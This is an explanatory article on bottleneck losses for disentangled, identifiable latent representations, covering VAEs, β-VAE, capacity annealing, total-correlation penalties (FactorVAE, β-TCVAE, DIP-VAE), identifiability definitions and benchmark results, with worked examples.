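# Bottleneck losses for identifiable, factorised latent representations in neural networks

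## Factors, bottlenecks and identifiability

A bottleneck loss is a penalty used in training a neural network to limit how much information its internal variables carry, or how much those variables depend on one another. Researchers hope that each variable will then represent one property of the data, and that retraining the network from a different random start will produce the same variables. Training for accuracy alone guarantees neither, because a network can predict well even when each variable mixes several properties, and a second training run can mix them differently. Disentangled representation learning, the field that works on this problem, developed around small image datasets. Researchers have since applied its penalties to language models and to world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change.

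*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy dataset in which every image shows one white square on a black background, and only the square's horizontal position and size vary. The pixel at $(x, y)$ is white when $|x-p| \le r$ and $|y| \le r$, where $p$ is the horizontal position of the square's centre and $r$ is half its side length. Position and size are the *factors*, the properties that vary across the data. An image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, but $p$ and $r$ are enough to redraw it. Neither is stored in any particular pixel. Moving the square slightly to the right whitens a strip along its right edge and blackens a strip along its left edge, while enlarging it whitens strips along all four edges.

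An *encoder* is a network that computes a short list of numbers, called *latents*, from an image. A *decoder* is a second network that turns the latents back into an image. Ideally, one latent changes with $p$ but not with $r$, and another does the reverse. Each is then a *slot*, a latent (or block of latents) reserved for one factor.

### The autoencoder and the VAE

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the output matches the input. With two latents it can, in principle, redraw every square perfectly, but many different pairs of latents make this possible. One network might store $p$ and $r$. Another might store the positions of the left and right edges, $p-r$ and $p+r$, and a third might store some nonlinear function of both. The reconstruction error is zero in each case, so the training objective does not favour any of them.

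Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which supplies the bottleneck that most of the later image work modifies. They start from an assumption about how data arise: nature first draws latents $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior, and then draws an image $x$ from a distribution $p(x|z)$ that depends on them. The decoder models $p(x|z)$. The encoder no longer outputs one value per latent but a distribution $q(z|x)$, in the usual version a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent $j$. During training the network samples $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard Gaussian noise. Keeping the noise in a separate variable lets ordinary gradient methods adjust $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$. The loss for one image is

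$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The reconstruction term, $-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]$, is small when the decoder assigns high probability to the original image, given latents sampled from the encoder's output. It is a cross-entropy for black-and-white pixels, and for a Gaussian decoder with variance $s^2$ it is the squared error divided by $2s^2$, plus a constant.

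The other part of the loss is the KL term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z) - \log p(z)]$, is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on which of the two comes first. Kingma and Welling take the prior to be a standard Gaussian for every latent, independently, and the KL term then has a closed form:

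$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

A latent with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every image carries no information about the image and adds nothing to the KL penalty. If a latent instead records the square's position with $\sigma_j = 0.1$, and its means spread out so that it has variance one over the whole dataset, its average penalty is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). Halving $\sigma_j$ makes the record more precise and adds one bit to the penalty. Training therefore keeps a latent informative only where it improves reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. Kingma and Welling saw a sign of this in their experiments on handwritten digits and faces, where adding superfluous latents did not lead to overfitting. They attributed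 this to the regularising effect of the bound.

"The bound" refers to the origin of the loss, whose negative is a lower limit on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. The gap is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true distribution of latents given the image. The derivation does not involve factors or interpretability. It fixes the relative weight of the two terms at one, but a larger assumed decoder variance $s^2$ shrinks the squared error relative to the KL term. Conversely, *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains a hand-set weight between the terms as a choice of decoder variance.

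### Mutual information and total correlation

The *mutual information* between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In symbols,

$$I(X;Y) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p(x)\,p(y)\big) = H(X) - H(X|Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty. If the square has eight equally likely positions, its position has an entropy of three bits, and a latent that shows only whether the square is in the left or the right half has one bit of mutual information with it. The VAE's KL term is a bottleneck in exactly this sense. Averaged over the dataset it equals $I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\|p(z))$, where $q(z)$ is the distribution of the latents over all images taken together. The second quantity cannot be negative, so the average KL term is an upper limit on how much information the latents carry about the image.

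*Total correlation* measures dependence among the latents themselves:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Total correlation is zero exactly when the latents are independent. For two latents it equals their mutual information, but for more it also includes dependence that pairwise checks cannot detect. For example, if two latents are independent fair coin flips and a third records whether they agree, any two of the three are independent, yet together they determine the third. The total correlation is one bit.

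### Two older ideas

The wish to limit information has its standard statement in Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. Their question was which part of a signal is relevant, and they answered it by naming a second signal: the relevant information in a face image might be what it reveals about the person's name, and in a speech sound what it reveals about the word. Given an input $X$ and a target $Y$, one looks for a code $\tilde X$, computed from $X$ with some randomness allowed, that minimises

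$$I(\tilde X; X) - \beta\, I(\tilde X; Y).$$

*Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explains that only compression matters as $\beta$ goes to zero, and that prediction dominates as $\beta$ grows. In the later β-VAE, $\beta$ multiplies the compression term instead, so a larger value means a tighter bottleneck. The code can never hold more information about $Y$ than $X$ does. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, derives this limit from the data processing inequality. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the choice of mutual information as the measure was first motivated by intuition about relevance, and a link to a well-posed coding problem was established only later.

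Compression of this kind does not by itself give one factor per latent, because it limits how much information the code holds but not how that information is divided among the latents. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding of a variable, so a code that holds noisy versions of the square's position and size scores the same as one that holds the sum and difference of those noisy versions.

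In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses recode their input to remove redundancy, and he later argued for codes whose elements are statistically independent. Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a training method, predictability minimisation, in 1992. For each unit of the code, a separate network is trained to predict it from the other units, while the unit is trained to be as unpredictable as possible. Independent component analysis (ICA), which Pierre Comon set out in a 1994 paper, models the observations as an unknown linear mixture of independent sources and estimates a transformation that undoes the mixing. A VAE with an independent prior combines a bottleneck with a preference for independence, since its KL term penalises both the information the latents carry about the input and any departure of their overall distribution from independence.

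### Two meanings of identifiability

A representation is *identifiable* when every optimal solution to the training problem gives the same representation, up to a stated ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues point out that researchers have used the word for two different properties. They define each with an error tolerance, because exact agreement is unrealistic for neural networks.

Let $f_\theta$ be the encoder of a network with parameters $\theta$, and consider all parameter settings that minimise the expected loss. Let $\mathcal H$ be a family of transformations that one agrees to regard as harmless. The representation is *statistically* identifiable up to $\mathcal H$, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if for any two optimal settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ there is some $h$ in $\mathcal H$ such that

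$$\| f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \| \le \epsilon.$$

The norm measures the worst case, so after the transformation the latents may differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every input outside a set with probability zero. In practice, one tests for this by changing the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, and comparing the results.

*Structural* identifiability brings in the true factors $u(x)$ that generated each input. It requires that for every optimal $\theta$ there is some $h$ in $\mathcal H$ with

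$$\| h \circ f_\theta - u \| \le \epsilon.$$

The strength of an identifiability result depends on $\mathcal H$, which may contain all invertible linear maps, only rigid ones (rotations, reflections and shifts), or only *signed permutations*, which reorder the latents and flip signs. Nearly everyone accepts ambiguity up to signed permutations, because the data cannot determine whether position should be latent 1 or latent 2, or whether it should increase from left to right or from right to left.

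Suppose that every training run on the squares returned the left edge and the right edge. The representation would be statistically identifiable in the strictest sense. It would not be structurally identifiable with respect to position $p$ and size $r$ up to signed permutations, but it would be up to linear maps, since the edges $p-r$ and $p+r$ are linear in $p$ and $r$. Structural identifiability does, however, imply statistical identifiability. If, up to signed permutations, two runs each lie within $\epsilon$ of the same true factors, then they lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other by the triangle inequality. This is a special case of a result that Nelson and colleagues prove for any bounded family of transformations. Agreement between seeds is therefore necessary evidence for recovery of the true factors, and it is the only one of the two properties that anyone can check on data whose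 factors are unknown.

### Why independence is not enough

Let the true factors be two independent standard Gaussian variables $z_1$ and $z_2$. For the squares, set $p = a z_1$ and $r = r_0 + a z_2$, with $r_0$ large enough compared with $a$ that the size practically never comes out negative. The joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\Big),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the pair by an angle $\alpha$:

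$$w_1 = z_1\cos\alpha + z_2\sin\alpha, \qquad w_2 = -z_1\sin\alpha + z_2\cos\alpha.$$

A rotation preserves distances and areas, so $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$ and $(w_1, w_2)$ has the same density as $(z_1, z_2)$. The new latents are again independent standard Gaussians, with a total correlation of zero. At 45 degrees, $w_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $w_2 = (z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt 2$. Since the right edge lies at $p + r = r_0 + a(z_1 + z_2)$, $w_1$ is the position of the right edge up to scale and shift, and $w_2$ is likewise the position of the left edge with its sign reversed. A decoder that first rotates $w$ back and then draws the square produces the same images with the same probabilities. Neither unlimited data of this kind nor any penalty computed from the distribution of the latents could therefore distinguish a model whose latents are position and size from one whose latents are the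 left and right edges.

The VAE loss has the same problem when the encoder's two standard deviations are equal. The rotated encoder is then still a Gaussian with independent coordinates, the sum of the squared means is unchanged, and the loss is identical at every angle. If the standard deviations differ, the rotated encoder has correlated noise, which the usual encoder cannot represent, and the loss may then be lower at some angles than at others. Any such difference comes from the restriction to uncorrelated noise, which Kingma and Welling call a simplifying choice, and the loss need not be lowest at the angle that matches the true factors.

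Gaussians are the exception in the linear case. If the two factors are uniform instead, their joint distribution fills a square. After a rotation of 45 degrees it fills a diamond, and the coordinates are no longer independent, because when one is near its extreme, the other must be near zero. Linear ICA uses this dependence to recover the factors. It first whitens the data, which removes correlations and gives every direction unit variance, so that only a rotation remains unknown. It then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian, or optimises another contrast function that singles out independent coordinates. Comon's theorem, which Nelson and colleagues restate, guarantees recovery up to order and scale provided that at most one source is Gaussian. Fixing the scale at unit variance leaves a signed permutation.

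The guarantee needs linear mixing, and the map from position and size to pixels is not linear. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues explain in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) that when the mixing can be any smooth function, many sets of independent latents fit the data but differ from the true sources in non-trivial ways. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this obstacle extends to every factorised prior. A method that recovers the factors must therefore rely on more than independence, whether that is the architecture, extra data, or an assumption about how the factors affect the output.

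### Measuring success when the factors are known

Hsu and colleagues also proposed the set of scores called InfoMEC, which stands for modularity, explicitness and compactness. For each factor $s_i$ and latent $z_j$ they compute the mutual information and divide it by the factor's entropy, which gives the share of uncertainty about the factor that the latent removes:

$$\mathrm{NMI}_{ij} = \frac{I(s_i; z_j)}{H(s_i)}.$$

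*Modularity* is high when each latent encodes only one factor. It is the ratio of each latent's largest entry to the sum of its entries over all factors, averaged over latents and rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible value and 1 the best. *Compactness* is high when each factor is encoded in only one latent, and its formula is the same with factors and latents swapped. *Explicitness* is how well a simple model can predict each factor from all the latents together. Hsu and colleagues use linear regression for continuous factors, scored by $R^2$, and logistic regression for discrete ones.

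Suppose latent 1 removes 80% of the uncertainty about position and 20% of the uncertainty about size, while latent 2 removes 10% and 40% respectively. The largest share is 0.8 out of a total of 1.0 for latent 1 and 0.4 out of 0.5 for latent 2, so both ratios are 0.8. With two factors, the lowest possible ratio is 0.5, so modularity is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. Compactness is about 0.56, based on ratios of 0.8/0.9 for position and 0.4/0.6 for size.

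Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced the older measure, the mutual information gap, in 2018. It takes the difference between the two largest normalised entries for each factor and averages these gaps over factors. Here the gaps are 0.7 and 0.2, so the score is 0.45. Hsu and colleagues note that it measures only compactness. If one latent held half the information about position and half the information about size, and the other latent held none, the score would still be 0.5, even though the only active latent would mix both factors and modularity would be zero. When compactness and modularity conflict, as they must if there are more active latents than factors, Hsu and colleagues give modularity priority.

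The 45-degree rotation scores zero on both modularity and compactness, because each latent is equally informative about both factors. Its explicitness is 1, the maximum, because a linear model can undo the rotation. Real autoencoders show a milder version of this pattern. Hsu and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on the Shapes3D images, with twice as many latents as factors, and found an explicitness of 0.98 but a modularity of only 0.41. Nearly all the information about the factors was easy to read out, but it was spread across latents.

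The scores depend on how one estimates mutual information for continuous latents. Earlier work often sorted the values into bins, and Hsu and colleagues show that the choice of bins can change the result drastically. They use a nearest-neighbour estimator, which proved much steadier. They also report that DCI, a widely used older set of scores based on decision trees, changes with the maximum tree depth. Scores from different papers are comparable only when the metric and the estimator match.

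All of these scores require the true factors, which is why the field relies on datasets whose makers generated or staged every image. The simplest is dSprites (2017), computer-drawn flat shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. Hsu and colleagues use four others:

| Dataset | Factors | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 6 | 480,000 | Rendered object in a simple room; colours, size, shape and camera angle vary |
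| MPI3D | 7 | 460,800 | Real robot arm holding objects |
| Falcor3D | 7 | 233,280 | One rendered scene under changing light and camera position |
| Isaac3D | 9 | 737,280 | Rendered robot arm holding objects in a kitchen |

Each of the four benchmarks contains exactly one image for every combination of factor values, so the factors are exactly independent, which is rare in natural photographs. Shapes3D, for instance, has 480,000 images, covering all combinations of ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen camera angles. Hsu and colleagues raise a related concern about their own results, because the factors in these benchmarks take discrete values and the images contain almost no noise.

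## β-VAE and the total-correlation penalties

The ordinary VAE loss gives the reconstruction term and the KL term equal weight. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a constant β:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

With β = 1, the β-VAE is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, an extra nat in the KL term has to improve the reconstruction term by at least four nats, or training will remove it. The best setting depends on the data. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) notes that Higgins and colleagues used values between 4 and 250.

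In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) compared a weak and a strong KL penalty on images of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1 the network spread the two positions over four latents, and with β = 150 it used two. Changing one latent of the β = 1 network, an ordinary VAE, in small steps usually moved the dot smoothly, but at some points the dot jumped, and nearby reconstructions sometimes contained two dots. Burgess and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between the encoder's distributions for different images. A strong KL penalty makes these distributions overlap, so a sampled latent could often have come from another image. These confusions damage the reconstruction least when images with neighbouring latents look alike, which favours a smooth arrangement.

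### A worked example with two directions

A linear model shows exactly what β does. The data are two independent Gaussian measurements with mean zero and variances 4 and 1.5. The decoder reconstructs each measurement as $w$ times its own latent and assumes noise of variance 1, so the reconstruction term is half the squared error plus a constant. The encoder gives each latent a mean $a x$, where $x$ is the corresponding measurement, and a variance $\sigma^2$.

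Consider one direction with variance $\lambda$, and let $D$ be its average squared reconstruction error. A standard result in information theory states that any code for a Gaussian variable with error $D$ must carry at least $\tfrac12\ln(\lambda/D)$ nats. The average KL term is never smaller than the information carried, so this direction contributes at least

$$\frac{D}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{\lambda}{D}, \qquad 0 < D \le \lambda,$$

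to the loss. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $\tfrac12(1 - \beta/D)$, which is zero at $D = \beta$. If $\lambda$ exceeds β, the best error is therefore β, and the latent carries $\tfrac12\ln(\lambda/\beta)$ nats. If $\lambda$ is β or less, the expression keeps falling until $D = \lambda$. The latent then carries nothing, and the decoder always returns the average value. The linear model reaches this lower limit with $\sigma^2 = \beta/\lambda$, $w = \sqrt{\lambda-\beta}$ and $a = w/\lambda$.

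| | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the direction with variance 4 | 0.69 nats | 0.35 nats |
| Information about the direction with variance 1.5 | 0.20 nats | 0 |
| Squared error, variance 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error, variance 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total squared error | 2 | 3.5 |

Doubling β from 1 to 2 halves the information about the larger direction and removes all information about the smaller one. It also makes the decoder a worse model of the data. The decoder generates measurements with variance $w^2 + 1$. At β = 1 the two variances are 4 and 1.5, exactly as in the data, but at β = 2 they are 3 and 1.

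The threshold applies to the variance a factor produces in the data, regardless of what the factor means. A factor that changes only a few pixels disappears before one that changes many, even if a person would care more about the first. The general threshold is $\beta s^2$, because a larger decoder variance $s^2$ has the same effect as a larger β.

If both directions have variance 4, then at any β below 4 both latents have the same noise variance, β/4. With equal noise, the VAE loss is the same at every angle of rotation, so increasing β narrows the bottleneck without determining the axes.

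With variances 4 and 1.5, the loss is lowest for one pair of axes. Rotating the optimal decoder for β = 1 by 45 degrees and fitting the best encoder with uncorrelated noise to it raises the loss by about 0.12 nats. The best axes are the directions in which the data vary most and least, and these need not be the factors. Burgess and colleagues similarly hypothesise that factors in images align with latents because the factors contribute unequally to reconstruction and the encoder's noise is uncorrelated.

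### Raising the capacity during training

If we fix the total KL at $C$ nats in the unequal example instead of setting β, the first 0.49 nats all go to the direction with variance 4, because each additional nat removes more error there. Once the error in that direction has fallen to 1.5, the second latent comes into use, and the two latents share any further increase equally.

Burgess and colleagues built a training method on this order. Their loss is

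$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \gamma\,\big|\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\,\big|,$$

where γ is a fixed weight and $C$ rises from zero during training. The absolute value penalises too little information as well as too much. The intention is that the network first learns the factor that improves reconstruction most and then adds others in new latents without disturbing it. Since the final capacity is large enough for a good reconstruction, Burgess and colleagues claim robust disentangling without β-VAE's usual loss of image quality. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls the method AnnealedVAE.

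To examine the order in which factors appear, Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model on dSprites, the dataset of flat computer-drawn shapes. The model received the true factors directly and learned how strongly to scale each one and how much noise to add to it. As $C$ rose from 0.5 to 25 nats, the factors appeared at distinct points:

| Total capacity | Properties in the reconstruction |
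|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | Position |
| 7.3 nats | Position and scale |
| 15.4 nats | Position, scale and shape |
| 23.8 nats | Position, scale, shape and rotation |

Below 5 nats the model used only horizontal and vertical position, and it divided the capacity equally between them. This agrees with the linear example, in which directions of equal variance receive equal information. The experiment is good evidence about how much each factor helps reconstruction, but much weaker evidence about separation. Burgess and colleagues supplied the factors already separated, while an encoder that starts from pixels has to find them.

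*Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) tested this on pixel images of two balls with independent positions, using a weight of 150 in the loss and raising $C$ linearly to 12 nats. In most cases, different latents represented the two balls. The proposed explanation is again the order of learning: the network encodes the larger ball first because errors in reconstructing it add more to the loss. The schedule should probably help less if the balls are the same size.

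However, someone has to choose the schedule, and one that suits one dataset may not suit another. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that increasing the capacity by hand is hard to control and may harm disentanglement. It proposes using a diffusion model to increase the capacity automatically.

### What the KL term contains

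The average KL term is the sum of the information the latents carry, $I(x;z)$, and the divergence of their overall distribution $q(z)$ from the prior. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the second quantity again. Inside the logarithm of the KL term, they multiply and divide by $q(z)$ and by the product of the separate latent distributions:

$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \sum_j \log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}.$$

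The last sum relies on the prior being a product, $p(z) = \prod_j p(z_j)$. Averaging over images, and over latents sampled for each image, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\|p(z)\big) = \underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{per-latent KL}}.$$

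β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, although only total correlation concerns dependence between latents. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argue that a heavier penalty on mutual information may be neither necessary nor desirable for disentangling, and that it is the source of the poorer reconstructions. They and Chen and colleagues independently proposed to increase the weight of total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih call their method FactorVAE, and Chen and colleagues call theirs β-TCVAE. Kumar and colleagues had earlier proposed DIP-VAE, which leaves the VAE loss as it is and adds a penalty on the covariance of the latents.

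| Method | Weight of mutual information | Weight of total correlation | Weight of per-latent KL | Additional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | None |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | None |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | None |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | Covariance of the latents |

The capacity schedule does not distinguish between the parts, since it only holds their sum near $C$.

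In the two-direction example, the best encoder makes $q(z)$ equal to the prior. Total correlation and per-latent KL are then zero, and the whole KL term is mutual information. Raising β from 1 to 2 increases the squared error by 1.5 without making the latents more independent, because they already were. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE would keep both latents and an error of 2 at any penalty strength. They would not determine the axes in the equal-variance case either, since every rotated solution also has a total correlation of zero.

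Chen and colleagues tested how much the mutual-information term matters by removing it from the penalty. Performance did not change significantly, and they concluded that the weight on total correlation is the most useful one to tune.

### Estimating total correlation with a discriminator

Computing total correlation requires the density $q(z)$, an average of the encoder's distributions over every image in the dataset. For dSprites, that means evaluating 737,280 Gaussians for each sampled latent vector, which is impractical at every training step.

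Kim and Mnih avoid the calculation by training a second network, a discriminator. They encode a batch of images and sample a latent vector for each, which gives samples from $q(z)$. For a second batch they shuffle each latent's values separately among the images. Each latent then keeps its own distribution, but any connection between latents is lost, so the shuffled vectors are approximately samples from $\prod_j q(z_j)$. The discriminator receives vectors of both kinds and outputs $D(z)$, its estimated probability that a vector is unshuffled. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible discriminator outputs

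$$D(z) = \frac{q(z)}{q(z) + \prod_j q(z_j)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)} = \frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}.$$

The average of $\log[D/(1-D)]$ over unshuffled vectors is then the total correlation. If two latents are always both high or both low, shuffling produces mixed pairs that never occur in the original batch, and the discriminator can recognise them. If the latents are independent, shuffling leaves their distribution unchanged, so the best output is ½ everywhere and the logarithm is zero. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the VAE to reduce the estimated total correlation.

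Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, even with six layers of 1,000 units each. The true value still fell during training, and it fell further with a larger γ, so the gradients were useful even though the estimate was wrong. The method also adds a network with its own learning rate to tune. Kim and Mnih report that training is stable when batches are large enough, and batches of 64 images were enough for ten latents.

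They had first tried to estimate the total correlation without a discriminator, by averaging the encoder's distributions over one batch instead of the whole dataset. Even with 10,000 images in the batch, the estimate could be negative, although the true value never is. The encoder's Gaussians narrow during training, and in ten dimensions they hardly overlap. A latent vector sampled from an image outside the batch therefore lies far from every Gaussian in the average, so its estimated density is almost zero.

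### The minibatch estimate in β-TCVAE

Chen and colleagues keep the batch average but make sure that it includes the image from which each latent vector came. For a dataset of $N$ images and a batch of $M$, they estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\log q(z)] \approx \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\left[\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q\big(z^{(i)}\,|\,x_j\big)\right],$$

where $z^{(i)}$ is a sample from the encoder's distribution for image $i$. They estimate the separate densities $q(z_j)$ in a similar way. This needs no extra network and no further settings.

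Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased downward. Two extreme cases show the size of the bias. If the encoder's distributions do not overlap, only an image's own distribution contributes, the true density is $q(z|x_i)/N$, and the estimate of its logarithm is too low by $\ln M$. If all the distributions are identical, the estimate is too low by $\ln N$, about 13.5 nats for dSprites. These errors do not cancel in the total correlation, which subtracts the log densities of the individual latents from the joint log density. With ten latents that all match the prior, the true total correlation is zero, but the estimate is nine times 13.5, or about 122 nats.

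Training uses only the gradient, which is unaffected by constant offsets such as the one from the factor $1/(NM)$. But the error varies with the amount of overlap, which changes as the encoder learns, so the gradient is biased too. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues give a second estimator that weights an image's own distribution by $1/N$ and the others by approximately $1/M$. This estimator of $q(z)$ is unbiased, and exact when the batch is the whole dataset, but its logarithm is still biased for smaller batches.

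Xiao and Wang (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning with Wasserstein Total Correlation*, attribute part of the difficulty to the KL divergence. If two distributions do not overlap, their KL divergence is infinite however close they are, so an estimate from a batch can depend heavily on small differences between samples. Xiao and Wang instead define total correlation with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the samples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. This method also requires an auxiliary network.

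### The covariance penalty in DIP-VAE

Kumar and colleagues wanted the distribution of the inferred latents, $q(z)$, to match the independent prior more closely than the VAE loss achieves. The KL divergence between the two has no closed form, and they wished to avoid the instabilities of adversarial training, so they match covariances instead. The law of total covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z] = \mathbb{E}_x[\Sigma(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}_x[\mu(x)],$$

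where $\mu(x)$ is the encoder's mean and $\Sigma(x)$ its noise covariance. The usual encoder has uncorrelated noise, so any covariance between different latents comes from the means. DIP-VAE-I adds to the loss

$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(\mathrm{Cov}_x[\mu(x)]\big)_{ij}^2 + \lambda_d\sum_i\Big(\big(\mathrm{Cov}_x[\mu(x)]\big)_{ii}-1\Big)^2,$$

and DIP-VAE-II adds the same expression with the total covariance $\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]$. The term with weight $\lambda_{od}$ pushes covariances towards zero. A network could achieve that simply by shrinking all its means, so the term with weight $\lambda_d$ pulls each variance towards one. Kumar and colleagues calculate the covariances from the current batch. They also tried a running estimate over many batches, which brought no significant improvement.

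DIP-VAE-I penalises an unused latent, one that stays at mean 0 and variance 1, because its mean never varies. DIP-VAE-II does not, because the latent's total variance is already 1. If there are more latents than factors, DIP-VAE-I may therefore split one factor among several latents to keep the surplus ones active, and Kumar and colleagues recommend using DIP-VAE-II instead. In the two-direction example at β = 1, the means have variances of 0.75 and 0.33, so DIP-VAE-I pushes both latents to carry more information, while DIP-VAE-II leaves the solution unchanged.

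Covariance is easier to estimate than total correlation, but it measures only linear dependence. For example, rotating two independent uniform factors by 45 degrees produces a diamond-shaped distribution. With unit variances, its coordinates are uncorrelated and both versions of the penalty are zero, yet the total correlation is $1 - \ln 2$, or about 0.31 nats. Kumar and colleagues mention that one could also match higher moments and propose penalising the third-order ones, but these are also zero for this symmetric diamond.

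### The original comparisons

Kim and Mnih introduced a new disentanglement score because the classifier score of Higgins and colleagues could reach 100% even when a network had failed to encode a factor. One β-VAE scored 100% on dSprites with three latents that encoded the two position coordinates and scale, although it did not encode orientation. To compute the new score, they held one factor fixed, varied the others, and found the latent that varied least relative to its usual spread. A majority vote then assigned each latent to a factor, and the score was the share of correct assignments.

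On dSprites, with ten seeds per setting, FactorVAE reached an average score of about 0.82 at γ = 40, against 0.73 for β-VAE at β = 4. Both had a reconstruction error of about 45. On Shapes3D the best scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was lower (3,515 against 3,570). Neither method captured the shape factor reliably on dSprites, and both had trouble separating shape from scale on Shapes3D.

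Kim and Mnih also estimated the log-probability that each best-scoring model assigned to the images, where higher is better. FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites (−51.9 against −46.1) but better on Shapes3D (−3,520 against −3,534). An ordinary VAE did best on both datasets, with −43.3 on dSprites and −3,517 on Shapes3D.

Chen and colleagues scored models with their mutual information gap on dSprites and on rendered 3D faces. β-TCVAE had the highest median score. Across 40 random starts per setting, lower total correlation went with a higher score, though the relation was weaker for β-VAE. FactorVAE scored below β-VAE in their dSprites tests, which disagrees with Kim and Mnih's results. Chen and colleagues used fully connected networks for dSprites and found that FactorVAE performed poorly with them, whereas Kim and Mnih used convolutional networks, so the advantage of one loss over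 another depended on the architecture.

The spread between runs matters more for identifiability. Half of the β-TCVAE runs scored relatively high, but the others could still do poorly, although the runs differed only in their random initialisation. Runs that differ this much in quality cannot all have found the same latents up to order and sign. Good results became even less likely when Chen and colleagues sampled the pose factors of the faces unevenly or made them dependent, though β-TCVAE still did better than β-VAE.

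Xiao and Wang later ran all three methods with the same convolutional architecture, as baselines for their own method. The table gives Kim and Mnih's score and the reconstruction error.

| Dataset | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, score | 0.607 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| dSprites, error | 45.5 | 22.6 | 27.2 |
| Shapes3D, score | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| Shapes3D, error | 3,553.7 | 3,548.3 | 3,521.6 |
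| Cars3D, score | 0.919 | 0.930 | 0.909 |
| Cars3D, error | 1,412.5 | 1,462.0 | 1,452.5 |

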